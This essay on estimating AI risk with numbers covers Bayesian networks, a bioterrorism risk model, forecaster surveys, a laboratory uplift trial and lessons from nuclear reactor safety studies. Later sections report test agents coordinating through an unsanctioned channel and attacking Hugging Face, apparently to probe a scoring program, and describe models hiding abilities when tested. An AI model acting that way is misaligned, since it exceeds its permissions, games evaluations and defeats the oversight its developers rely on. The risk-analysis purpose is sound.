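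Like ratings in words, bands can hide changes, such as the rise from 2% to 5.25% in the ransomware example if one band covers 1% to 10%. They can also exaggerate changes, since an increase from 9% to 11% would move the scenario up a band. Bands therefore lose useful information about a familiar crime with good statistics. But specialists may disagree by a factor of 100 about a catastrophe that has never happened, so even a band whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit may be more precise than their knowledge justifies.

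The three-part formula accounts for some dependence, because assessors judge the chance of misuse given that the capability exists, and the chance of harm given that someone misuses it. But the last term covers every step of an attack. An assessor who thinks the same skill would help with five of those steps has to allow for that within a single judgement, whereas SaferAI's method estimates each step separately.

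### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. SaferAI's researchers use a simple network for their calculations, with the benchmark results at the top and the steps of one attack below. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI model's contribution to a type of cyber risk becomes unacceptable.

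Jackson and colleagues argue that a threshold should be a number, even if an uncertain one, so that people can tell when they are approaching it. Most of the developers' cyber thresholds they compare are in words, like the biology thresholds described earlier. An exception is Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, whose policy includes a threshold of a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their own approach with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold for it.

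A small invented network shows how this could work. A company thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model can write convincing personal messages without human help. A phishing attempt succeeds if the message gets past a filter and an employee then reveals a password:

| | Model has the ability | Model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Message gets past the filter | 40% | 20% |
| Employee then reveals a password | 25% | 10% |
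| Attempt succeeds | 10% | 2% |

The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Suppose the company's risk threshold is 5%. It now gives the model a test that a model with the ability passes 90% of the time and a model without it passes 20% of the time. The model passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it has the ability rises from 30% to:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

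The chance that an attempt succeeds rises to about 7.3%, which is over the threshold. If the company improves the filter so that half as many messages get through, the chance falls to about 3.6%. The company can therefore use the network to compare the effects of a test result and a planned defence against the same threshold, and update the estimate whenever it learns something new.

The model's ability affects both steps, and the network represents it as a cause of both. This avoids the error, described earlier for Anthropic's misalignment argument, of averaging each term separately and then multiplying the averages.

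Larger networks are hard to fill in. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. For example, a better filter leads criminals to change their messages, which leads the company to change the filter again. Analysts can represent this by adding copies of the variables for successive months, but every copy needs more estimates.

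A network can include several routes to the same harm, so modellers don't have to commit to one chain of events. They still have to choose the variables. A network for email phishing won't capture criminals' switch to phone calls with cloned voices unless the modellers have included calls.

### Dependence and the choice of scenarios

SaferAI's method deals with dependence between steps partly by asking experts to estimate each step's chance of success, assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker has a model with a given benchmark result. The questions can leave out earlier steps if each step can succeed only after all the ones before it have. Real attacks can repeat tactics or use them in a different order, so this condition won't always hold.

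The method also omits a link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. In the ransomware example, AI raises the success rate from 2% to 5.25%, which could make the crime more attractive than the experts assumed when they predicted 30 groups. If 45 groups took part, the expected harm would be $94.5 million instead of $63 million.

| | SaferAI's six steps | Banded assessment | Network for thresholds |
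|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A distribution of expected harm per year | A level of risk for each scenario, gathered in a report card | A probability to compare with a threshold |
| Choice of scenarios | A few combinations of attacker, target and type of attack | A search through the AI system's aspects and possible effects | The causes and defences that the analysts include for one type of risk |
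| Dependence between steps | Each step depends on the previous one and on a benchmark result | Later terms assume earlier ones, with an attack's steps judged together | Common causes appear as variables linked to every step they affect |

Including every correlation between quantities would not necessarily improve the estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that five quantities have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten have 45. Experts would have to guess each one, and the added uncertainty can outweigh the benefit of including it. Jackson and colleagues also report that most current risk models assume the quantities are independent. This is hard to justify here because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it.

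Participants in their workshop increasingly agreed that the field will need several models instead of one. A regulator who wants to know whether a threshold has been crossed needs the most accuracy near that threshold, while a company choosing between defences needs an accurate account of how each one interrupts an attack. Using different methods on the same risk can also expose hidden assumptions. If a simulation and a network give similar answers, that provides some reassurance, as long as they don't rely on the same experts and data. If the answers differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible, which may be easier to investigate than the overall estimate.

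## Estimating the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks

In one biological threat model, one person or a very small group uses AI to make a contagious virus and releases it to cause an epidemic. This threat model excludes governments, better-resourced groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. Researchers have studied it by multiplying a series of estimates, surveying forecasters and running a laboratory trial.

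### From a laboratory test to deaths per year

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimates how much AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic if nobody added safeguards. The estimate assumes two hypothetical findings. The first is from a randomised trial in which 11% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can make a virus as complex as influenza with AI, compared with 1% without it. The second is that AI helps these graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

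He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would overcome practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimates the first four separately for three groups. Arrows in the table show the values he changes when AI reaches the assumed level.

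| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per year (product) | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

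Without AI, 200,000 science graduates could make the virus, and 52,000 of them could also overcome the practical obstacles. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, those 52,000 would release a virus about once every 640 years. With AI, the number who could do both rises to 572,000 and the rate of attempts doubles, so they would release a virus about once every 29 years.

Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which he defines as one that kills at least 10,000 people. Adding the estimates for the three groups and multiplying by 20% gives an annual probability of an epidemic of 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. His own figures, from a Monte Carlo simulation, are 0.15% and 1.05%.

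An epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, so Righetti's probabilities imply about 3,750 deaths a year without AI and 26,000 with it. His headline figures are lower, at 2,000 and 14,000, apparently because they are medians of the simulated values, and a few very deadly epidemics raise the average much more than the median.

The assumption about science graduates accounts for only part of the increase. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Adding his changes one at a time shows how much each contributes, although the contributions depend on the order:

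| Change | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.59% |
| Others' laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The assumed test result alone therefore triples the risk, and the other changes more than double it again. The better attack plans do not raise the estimate, because Righetti does not change the share of people who overcome practical obstacles. If AI also helped people find new viruses capable of causing epidemics, he estimates that the annual probability would rise only slightly further, to 1.3%. In that case, his median estimate of deaths would reach 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic would be deadlier.

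### Which inputs are data

Righetti grades the evidence for each input:

| Input | Main evidence | Grade | 90% range for science graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | High | 10 million to 40 million |
| Laboratory success | Expert surveys and error rates in other technical work | Low | 0.1% to 4% |
| Practical success | Records of past plots, and a survey | Medium | 10% to 70% |
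| Attempts per million people per year | Past cases and comparisons with other violence | Low | 0.003 to 0.3 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | Mostly private conversations with experts | Low | 10% to 40% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | Records of natural epidemics | High | 100,000 to 10 million |

Only the first and last inputs rest mainly on data, and even the last assumes that a deliberate epidemic would resemble natural ones. The number of attempts is the hardest to estimate. Righetti counts about two science graduates in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, or roughly 0.01 per million a year. He also considers assassination attempts on American presidents, which have occurred at around 0.1 per million, and settles on 0.03 for science graduates. Public records probably miss many plots. Some specialists told him that the true rate of attempts involving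 the poison ricin in the United States was more than 30 times the official rate.

The range for the chance that a release starts an epidemic looks too narrow. Its upper end is only four times its lower end, even though Righetti grades the evidence as low and the experts he surveyed split into two camps over whether anyone already knows of a suitable virus.

Righetti also treats practical obstacles inconsistently. Reviewers pointed out that people who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably more capable than average in other ways. He agreed and wrote that he had raised his estimate from about 20% to 50%, but his tables use 26%. Using 50% would raise the annual probability with AI from 1.14% to almost 2%.

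The simulation gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Both probabilities rise with the number of willing attackers, which is uncertain, so the proportional increase from AI is less uncertain than either probability. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, then estimated every input. The group's median estimates were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures, which could have drawn their answers towards his, but some individual ranges still didn't overlap.

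### What forecasters expected

For the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger panel of 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 top forecasters. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

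The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and with various safeguards in place. The experts' median answers included:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a test of solving problems in virology experiments | 1.5% |
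| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections against people tricking AI models into giving dangerous answers, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Based on the difference between the medians, the two together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. An AI developer can't take credit for all of that reduction, since only governments can pass the law. Screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI.

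The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Righetti, who used some of their answers for his own inputs, reports that their estimates of laboratory success ranged over several orders of magnitude, even with the most extreme ones excluded.

The experts also misjudged the timing. Most expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the survey, taken literally, implied a risk of about 1.5% a year. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed another 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3%. The two surveys aren't fully comparable, because the second had a different panel and its question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion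 in damage. Still, people may react more strongly to an imagined test result than to a real one, perhaps because by the time a model passes a test they have seen its other limitations. This is a reason to be cautious about any estimate that depends on a hypothetical result, including Righetti's.

In the later survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, which is equivalent to expecting such an outbreak somewhere between once in 20,000 years and once a century.

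### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one of these inputs directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together simulated making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

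The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. With so few successes, the ratio between the groups' success rates could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't show that AI is useless to novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size would have had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

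The AI group also did better on other measures. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

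The participants could use Claude Opus 4, the model that raised average scores 2.5-fold in Anthropic's trial of written attack plans. The two ratios measure different things, but the contrast suggests that AI's help with written plans doesn't fully carry over to lab work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Novices using AI also had trouble recognising its mistakes, for example when it recommended the wrong materials.

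The trial may understate the risk in another respect, because a determined attacker could work for much longer than eight weeks. Righetti calculates from the median survey answers that 63% of successes among science graduates would come from people who persist for at least a year. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder.

Its results also reflect the models available in mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case for the best current AI. In another study, Scale Labs and its partners found that novices with AI consistently outperformed those with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. But the tasks were done on computers, so the study doesn't show whether novices would have the same advantage in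 a laboratory.

Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it, both too high. Virologists overestimated the most, although there were only 17 of them. After learning the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

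### Putting the trial's result into the calculation

The trial's estimate of uplift can replace Righetti's assumption about science graduates. The table multiplies the graduates' 1% laboratory success rate by each uplift value and keeps every other input at its level without AI. Expected deaths are the annual probability times 2.5 million.

| Uplift | Laboratory success | Annual probability | Expected deaths per year |
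|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end) | 0.74% | 0.15% | 3,900 |
| 1 (no effect) | 1% | 0.16% | 4,100 |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 1.42% | 0.18% | 4,400 |
| 2.62 (upper end) | 2.62% | 0.21% | 5,300 |
| 11 (Righetti's assumption) | 11% | 0.47% | 11,900 |

Across the trial's whole interval, the effect of AI ranges from about 200 fewer expected deaths a year to 1,300 more. The total changes less than the uplift does because biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, and this calculation assumes AI doesn't help them.

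The interval applies to a typical task, but making a virus takes several. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 2.62 on each of three tasks, it would multiply the chance of succeeding at all three by 18, and the annual probability would be about 0.7%. The trial doesn't support an increase that large, because Hong and colleagues also estimated the uplift for the core tasks separately and got 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Using those values would barely change the table.

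A harder problem is whether to apply the trial's result as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. In the trial, 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, so an uplift of 2.62 would add 10.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 10 Righetti assumes. Adding 10.7 points to his 1% success rate would give an annual probability of about 0.5%, more than twice the figure in the table. The ratio is probably the better choice, since help that gets one more person in ten through a simplified exercise is unlikely to get as many through a complete project. Also, at the lower end of the interval, subtracting the loss in percentage points would give a negative success rate. Even if the uplift were measured perfectly, the estimated risk would still depend on this choice.

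Uncertainty about the number of attackers matters more than uncertainty about uplift. Righetti's 90% range for attempts by biology PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year. Changing only that input, assuming no AI assistance, moves the annual probability from 0.05% to 1.2%. A larger trial could narrow the estimate of uplift but couldn't measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

The two uncertainties also interact. Righetti finds that median deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, median deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial with paid volunteers can't measure whether easier attacks would attract more attackers.

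Parry and colleagues provide one check on the calculation. When their forecasters considered a future trial in which 25% of people succeed with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If laboratory success rises fivefold for both science graduates and others in Righetti's model, the annual probability also doubles, from 0.16% to 0.33%. The agreement is encouraging, but the results are not independent, because Righetti is an author of the first survey and of the laboratory trial, and Williams worked on both surveys.

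### Why developers use the trials but rate the risk in words

Developers can use laboratory trials to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold such as "significantly helps novices". Such a threshold concerns mainly one of Righetti's inputs, so developers can make this judgement without estimating the other five. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues.

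Estimating the total risk requires all six quantities, including the rate of attempts, which Righetti thinks government agencies with private information are better placed to study. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts are also concerned about the laboratory side, including uncertain biological data and the difficulty of measuring hands-on skill.

Righetti's estimate is also for a world without added safeguards. To find the risk that remains with safeguards in place, a developer would have to estimate how often they fail, including failures it doesn't know about, like the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

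The result would be awkward to publish because Righetti's 90% range with AI would run from "very low" to above "low" on the ranges used earlier to put numbers on Anthropic's ratings. Secrecy is a weaker reason to avoid numbers, since Righetti withholds some of his reasoning about which viruses could cause an epidemic but publishes the probability he derived from it.

Most safety frameworks also have no rule that would use such an estimate. Righetti argues that his scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because 12,000 additional deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion. But that definition sets a threshold only for severity, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet it however unlikely it was. The British government's National Risk Register also rates likelihood, and the increase in Righetti's scenario moves the risk into a more serious category on its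 grid.

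## Objections to quantifying AI risk, and the replies

Righetti calculates a probability for an event that has never happened, and some critics think nobody should attempt this. Nuclear engineers had the same dispute in the 1970s. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, set out to estimate for the American government how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, found Rasmussen's proposed method convincing but still wondered whether they dared to undertake such a study yet.

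The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975) estimated the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Rasmussen's team couldn't calculate this from past core melts, because the ordinary type of power reactor had never had one. Instead they divided the reactor into parts such as valves and pumps, found or estimated a failure rate for each part, and combined the rates using fault trees and event trees. They analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100.

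The Commission later set up a panel to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but found serious faults in how the team had applied it. Many of the objections they considered recur in the debate about AI.

### "There are no base rates"

One objection is that a probability is meaningful only if a base rate supports it, meaning a record of how often something happens in a known set of cases. By this argument, AI has never caused a catastrophe from which anyone could calculate a base rate, so a figure such as 1% a year is made up.

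The first premise is too strong. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of expert judgement by comparing it to horse racing, where the starting odds reflect the opinions of experienced people and match the results remarkably well over the long run. But people who bet on horses see the results of many races. The reviewers worried most about judgements on matters where nobody had experience, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. They also pointed out that no expert had guessed the probability of a core melt as a whole. The experts had judged only some of the steps leading to one, and many of those steps resembled events they knew.

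Researchers have now also measured how often some of the steps towards an AI catastrophe occur in tests. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% (95% interval roughly 4.5% to 14%). The models had internet access, and their classifiers were off.

The 8% estimates how often such an action occurs in runs like these. The rate in a public product could differ, because customers set other tasks and the classifiers are on. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for that difference. If many of the 122 runs repeated the same few tasks, the interval is too narrow even for sampling error, because runs on the same task tend to have similar results.

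Several more things must also happen before an unsanctioned action becomes a catastrophe. In an event tree, the 8% could go on the first branch, but the later branches need separate estimates of how often the action reaches a real system, how often somebody stops it, and how much damage it does if nobody stops it. A test of this size can't provide those estimates for rare outcomes. Even if none of 122 runs caused serious harm, that would rule out only rates above about 2.4% per run, with 95% confidence.

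The test conditions do occur outside the Institute, because developers also test models without their usual safeguards. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to a commentary in Breakthrough Journal, OpenAI had intentionally disabled its standard safeguards, set some impossible tasks and confined the agents in a poorly secured test environment.

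The 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, so their choices weren't independent, and the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Of these agents, 700, or 58%, attacked an outside company, but that doesn't mean 58% of agents will do so under such conditions. To calculate a rate, analysts would need to know how many comparable tests ended without a break-in. Anthropic's disclosure of break-ins during its own tests adds to the number of incidents, but it doesn't include the number of uneventful tests.

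Critics are right that there are no catastrophes to count, but there are now possible precursors to count. Developers could improve the estimates considerably by publishing how many tests they run under each set of conditions, including the tests in which nothing went wrong.

### "Attackers adapt"

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised a formula that American officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Analysts multiply similar quantities to estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks.

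One objection is that a defender who calculates risk by multiplying the probability of attack by other terms treats that probability as fixed, whereas attackers choose their targets after studying the defences. Because the probability changes with the defences, the calculation can lead the defender to protect the wrong thing.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate this with a choice between two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths if it succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths if either succeeds to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants it to succeed.

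A defender who looks only at the two probabilities expects attack B and protects heavily against it. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker chooses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected deaths are:

- heavy protection against B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000
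- light protection against both: 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000

Light protection against both saves 36,000 more lives. The defender's figures for A and B were correct, but the defender overlooked what the attacker could learn.

If the defender doesn't know how much the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend comparing the defences across all the possibilities and choosing the one with the least bad worst case. Applying their assumptions to three possibilities gives these expected deaths:

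| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Light protection against both is never worse than 144,000, while heavy protection against B could be as bad as 342,000. The defender can make this choice without assigning a probability to what the attacker knows, but still needs the other numbers in the example.

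A published estimate can also change the risk it describes. Brown and Cox imagine terrorists who read the defender's ranking of five attacks. The terrorists avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. Other terrorists might pick whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would predict their choice equally well.

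AI developers face a version of this problem when attackers can switch models. If a developer blocks half of the criminals who use its model, and those it blocks all move to a rival's equally capable model, its estimate of its own contribution to the risk halves but the number of attacks stays the same. The argument has less force against estimates of accidents, since nobody is looking for the weakest safeguard when a faulty backup program fails. Misaligned AI systems may be more like attackers if they can detect which of their actions people monitor.

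Cox's criticism supports a narrower conclusion than "do not quantify". His proposed alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is also a calculation, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences. Another option is to ask experts to estimate the total damage per year, so that they can allow for attackers' reactions in one judgement. However, this makes it harder to see which step a new safeguard would affect, or why two experts disagree.

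### "The list of scenarios is incomplete"

Critics' third argument is that analysts can't show a system is safe by adding up the risks from a list of scenarios. Nobody can list every route to a catastrophe, so the total leaves out some risk, and nobody knows how much.

Lewis and colleagues accepted that a complete analysis is impossible in principle, even for a reactor. They asked whether analysts could give reasonable assurance that the omitted contributions to risk were small. They found that assurance lacking in places, and were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed. Fires also fitted the method badly, because a fault tree treats a part such as a valve as either working or failed, while fires vary in size and in how soon people put them out.

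The incident at Hugging Face is a test of how complete AI developers' lists of threats are. The published threat models included the broad categories it falls under. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, Google DeepMind includes misalignment, and the EU's code requires developers to assess both cyberattacks and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the deaths, injuries or losses are far greater than any reported from this incident.

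The published threat models match the incident much less closely at the level of scenarios. OpenAI's published cyber thresholds concern what a model could do, and its framework requires safeguards during development only above the higher threshold. Anthropic's eight pathways include a model that copies itself to outside computers and one that undermines research at other developers. None of the published threat models described earlier includes what happened, in which hundreds of agents in a developer's own test coordinated through an unsanctioned channel and attacked another company. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, and those threat models don't include that motive either. Developers may have considered something similar in private.

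Writing down this scenario would have given a company a reason to check whether its agents could reach one another and the internet. If it had written only "cyberattacks", it could have spent the same effort on stopping criminals from misusing its public product.

The premise that lists of scenarios are incomplete is therefore well supported, but it applies at least as much to threat models without numbers as to risk estimates. Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for unlisted scenarios at least includes them in the total. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should estimate that entry. They reviewed five developers' frameworks from early 2025 and found that none included a process for assigning probabilities. They think even an order-of-magnitude guess would help, because a 20% chance of disaster through unforeseen routes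 calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

A guess at the risk from unlisted scenarios would have little evidence behind it. Its main use would be to prevent a company from treating that risk as zero, as it does when it adds up only the listed scenarios.

### "Numbers invite false confidence and can be tuned"

One objection is that publishing numbers would mislead people more than publishing words, because readers mistake a precise figure for a measurement. On this view, an analyst can often get very different figures from the same evidence by making choices that readers never notice, and a company that benefits from a low estimate can make the choices that produce one.

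The Reactor Safety Study contains a striking example of such a choice. Control rods shut down a reactor when they enter its core, and Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. They put the probability for a single rod at about 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 affects all the rods at once, it is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as a lower and an upper limit and took the square root of their product:

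√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two limits is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times as high. There was no evidence for choosing one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They preferred an estimate that made more use of experience. During a test at a German reactor of American design, the shutdown system had turned out not to work. One such failure in 659 reactor-years of operation is about 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a failure would go unnoticed for an average of two weeks, so the probability that the system is out of order when operators need it is:

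0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006

This is four to five times the study's figure. The reviewers also found choices that raised the estimated risk, and couldn't determine whether the study's overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had said that their results could be wrong by a factor of 5. The reviewers were certain that this range was too narrow, but they had no better figure to offer.

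People who thought the study too pessimistic about reactors broadly agreed that its error bounds were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites an electricity industry research institute that conceded only that the error bounds were perhaps understated, and not necessarily by much.

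The premise about false confidence also held. Lewis and colleagues found that the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, didn't emphasize the uncertainties enough, and that people had misused the study to judge whether reactors were acceptably safe. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission's response that it did not regard the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable.

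The main reply to the objection is that stated assumptions give critics something specific to correct. The reviewers could find the square root, object to it and calculate what difference it made only because the team had written it down. When a company rates a risk "low" without showing its reasoning, it may have made an equally arbitrary choice that nobody outside the company can find.

The reply works only if people can follow the calculation. Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable", and a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document summarises their complaint that the study's lack of clarity had crippled many attempts at peer review. The study's staff had also ignored or evaded some sound criticisms. If a developer published a probability with hundreds of pages of unreadable calculations, it would satisfy the demand for a number, but the number would not be much easier to check.

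A further safeguard is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change one assumption at a time and see how much the result changes. If they had done this with the control rods, they would have seen that the choice of average mattered enormously. In such cases, the reviewers recommended giving upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure, and carrying the uncertainty through every later stage of the calculation. A company can still choose bounds that suit it, but readers can ask why it left out a particular value.

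Outside checks can make tuning harder. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought developers should have to build at least the basic risk models, and independent evaluators should challenge those models with their own information. The participants also warned that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Independence may still not be enough. The participants noted that governments with an interest in low estimates had pressured the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which many people see as a precedent for assessing AI.

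### What Three Mile Island confirmed

In March 1979, six months after the review appeared, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island power station. A valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The Reactor Safety Study had identified the main elements of this accident. Rasmussen's team found that disturbances in normal operation, small losses of coolant and human errors contributed significantly to the risk, whereas many engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the Commission had not adjusted its research and regulation accordingly. The accident strongly supported that complaint, and the case for using the study to decide which dangers deserved more attention.

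The accident was much weaker evidence about the probability. One core melt in the 659 reactor-years that the reviewers had used in their control-rod calculation is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 120 per reactor-year (the 95% interval). In a television interview (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*), Lewis had agreed that the study's findings might be correct even though nobody could measure whether they were.

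The history therefore supports using uncertain numbers to compare dangers more than relying on their absolute values. It is only one case, and a favourable one for the method, because engineers had drawings of every pipe and records of how often many parts failed. AI developers have neither for the inside of a model. The reviewers' advice for systems with poor data may suit AI better. They recommended using the method to map accident sequences and state the limits of knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" more than the evidence allowed, apart from setting bounds.

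### "The AI system might influence its own assessment"

A reactor can't find out that engineers are inspecting it and behave differently. Collman and colleagues emphasise that an AI system might. They wrote in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, though they spoke only for themselves. Stated as an argument against risk estimates, their concern has these steps:

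1. Developers estimate the risk from a model largely on the basis of how it behaves in tests.
2. A sufficiently capable model could recognise a test and hide its abilities or intentions.
3. The models most able to do this are among the most dangerous.
4. The estimates are therefore least reliable when the risk is greatest.

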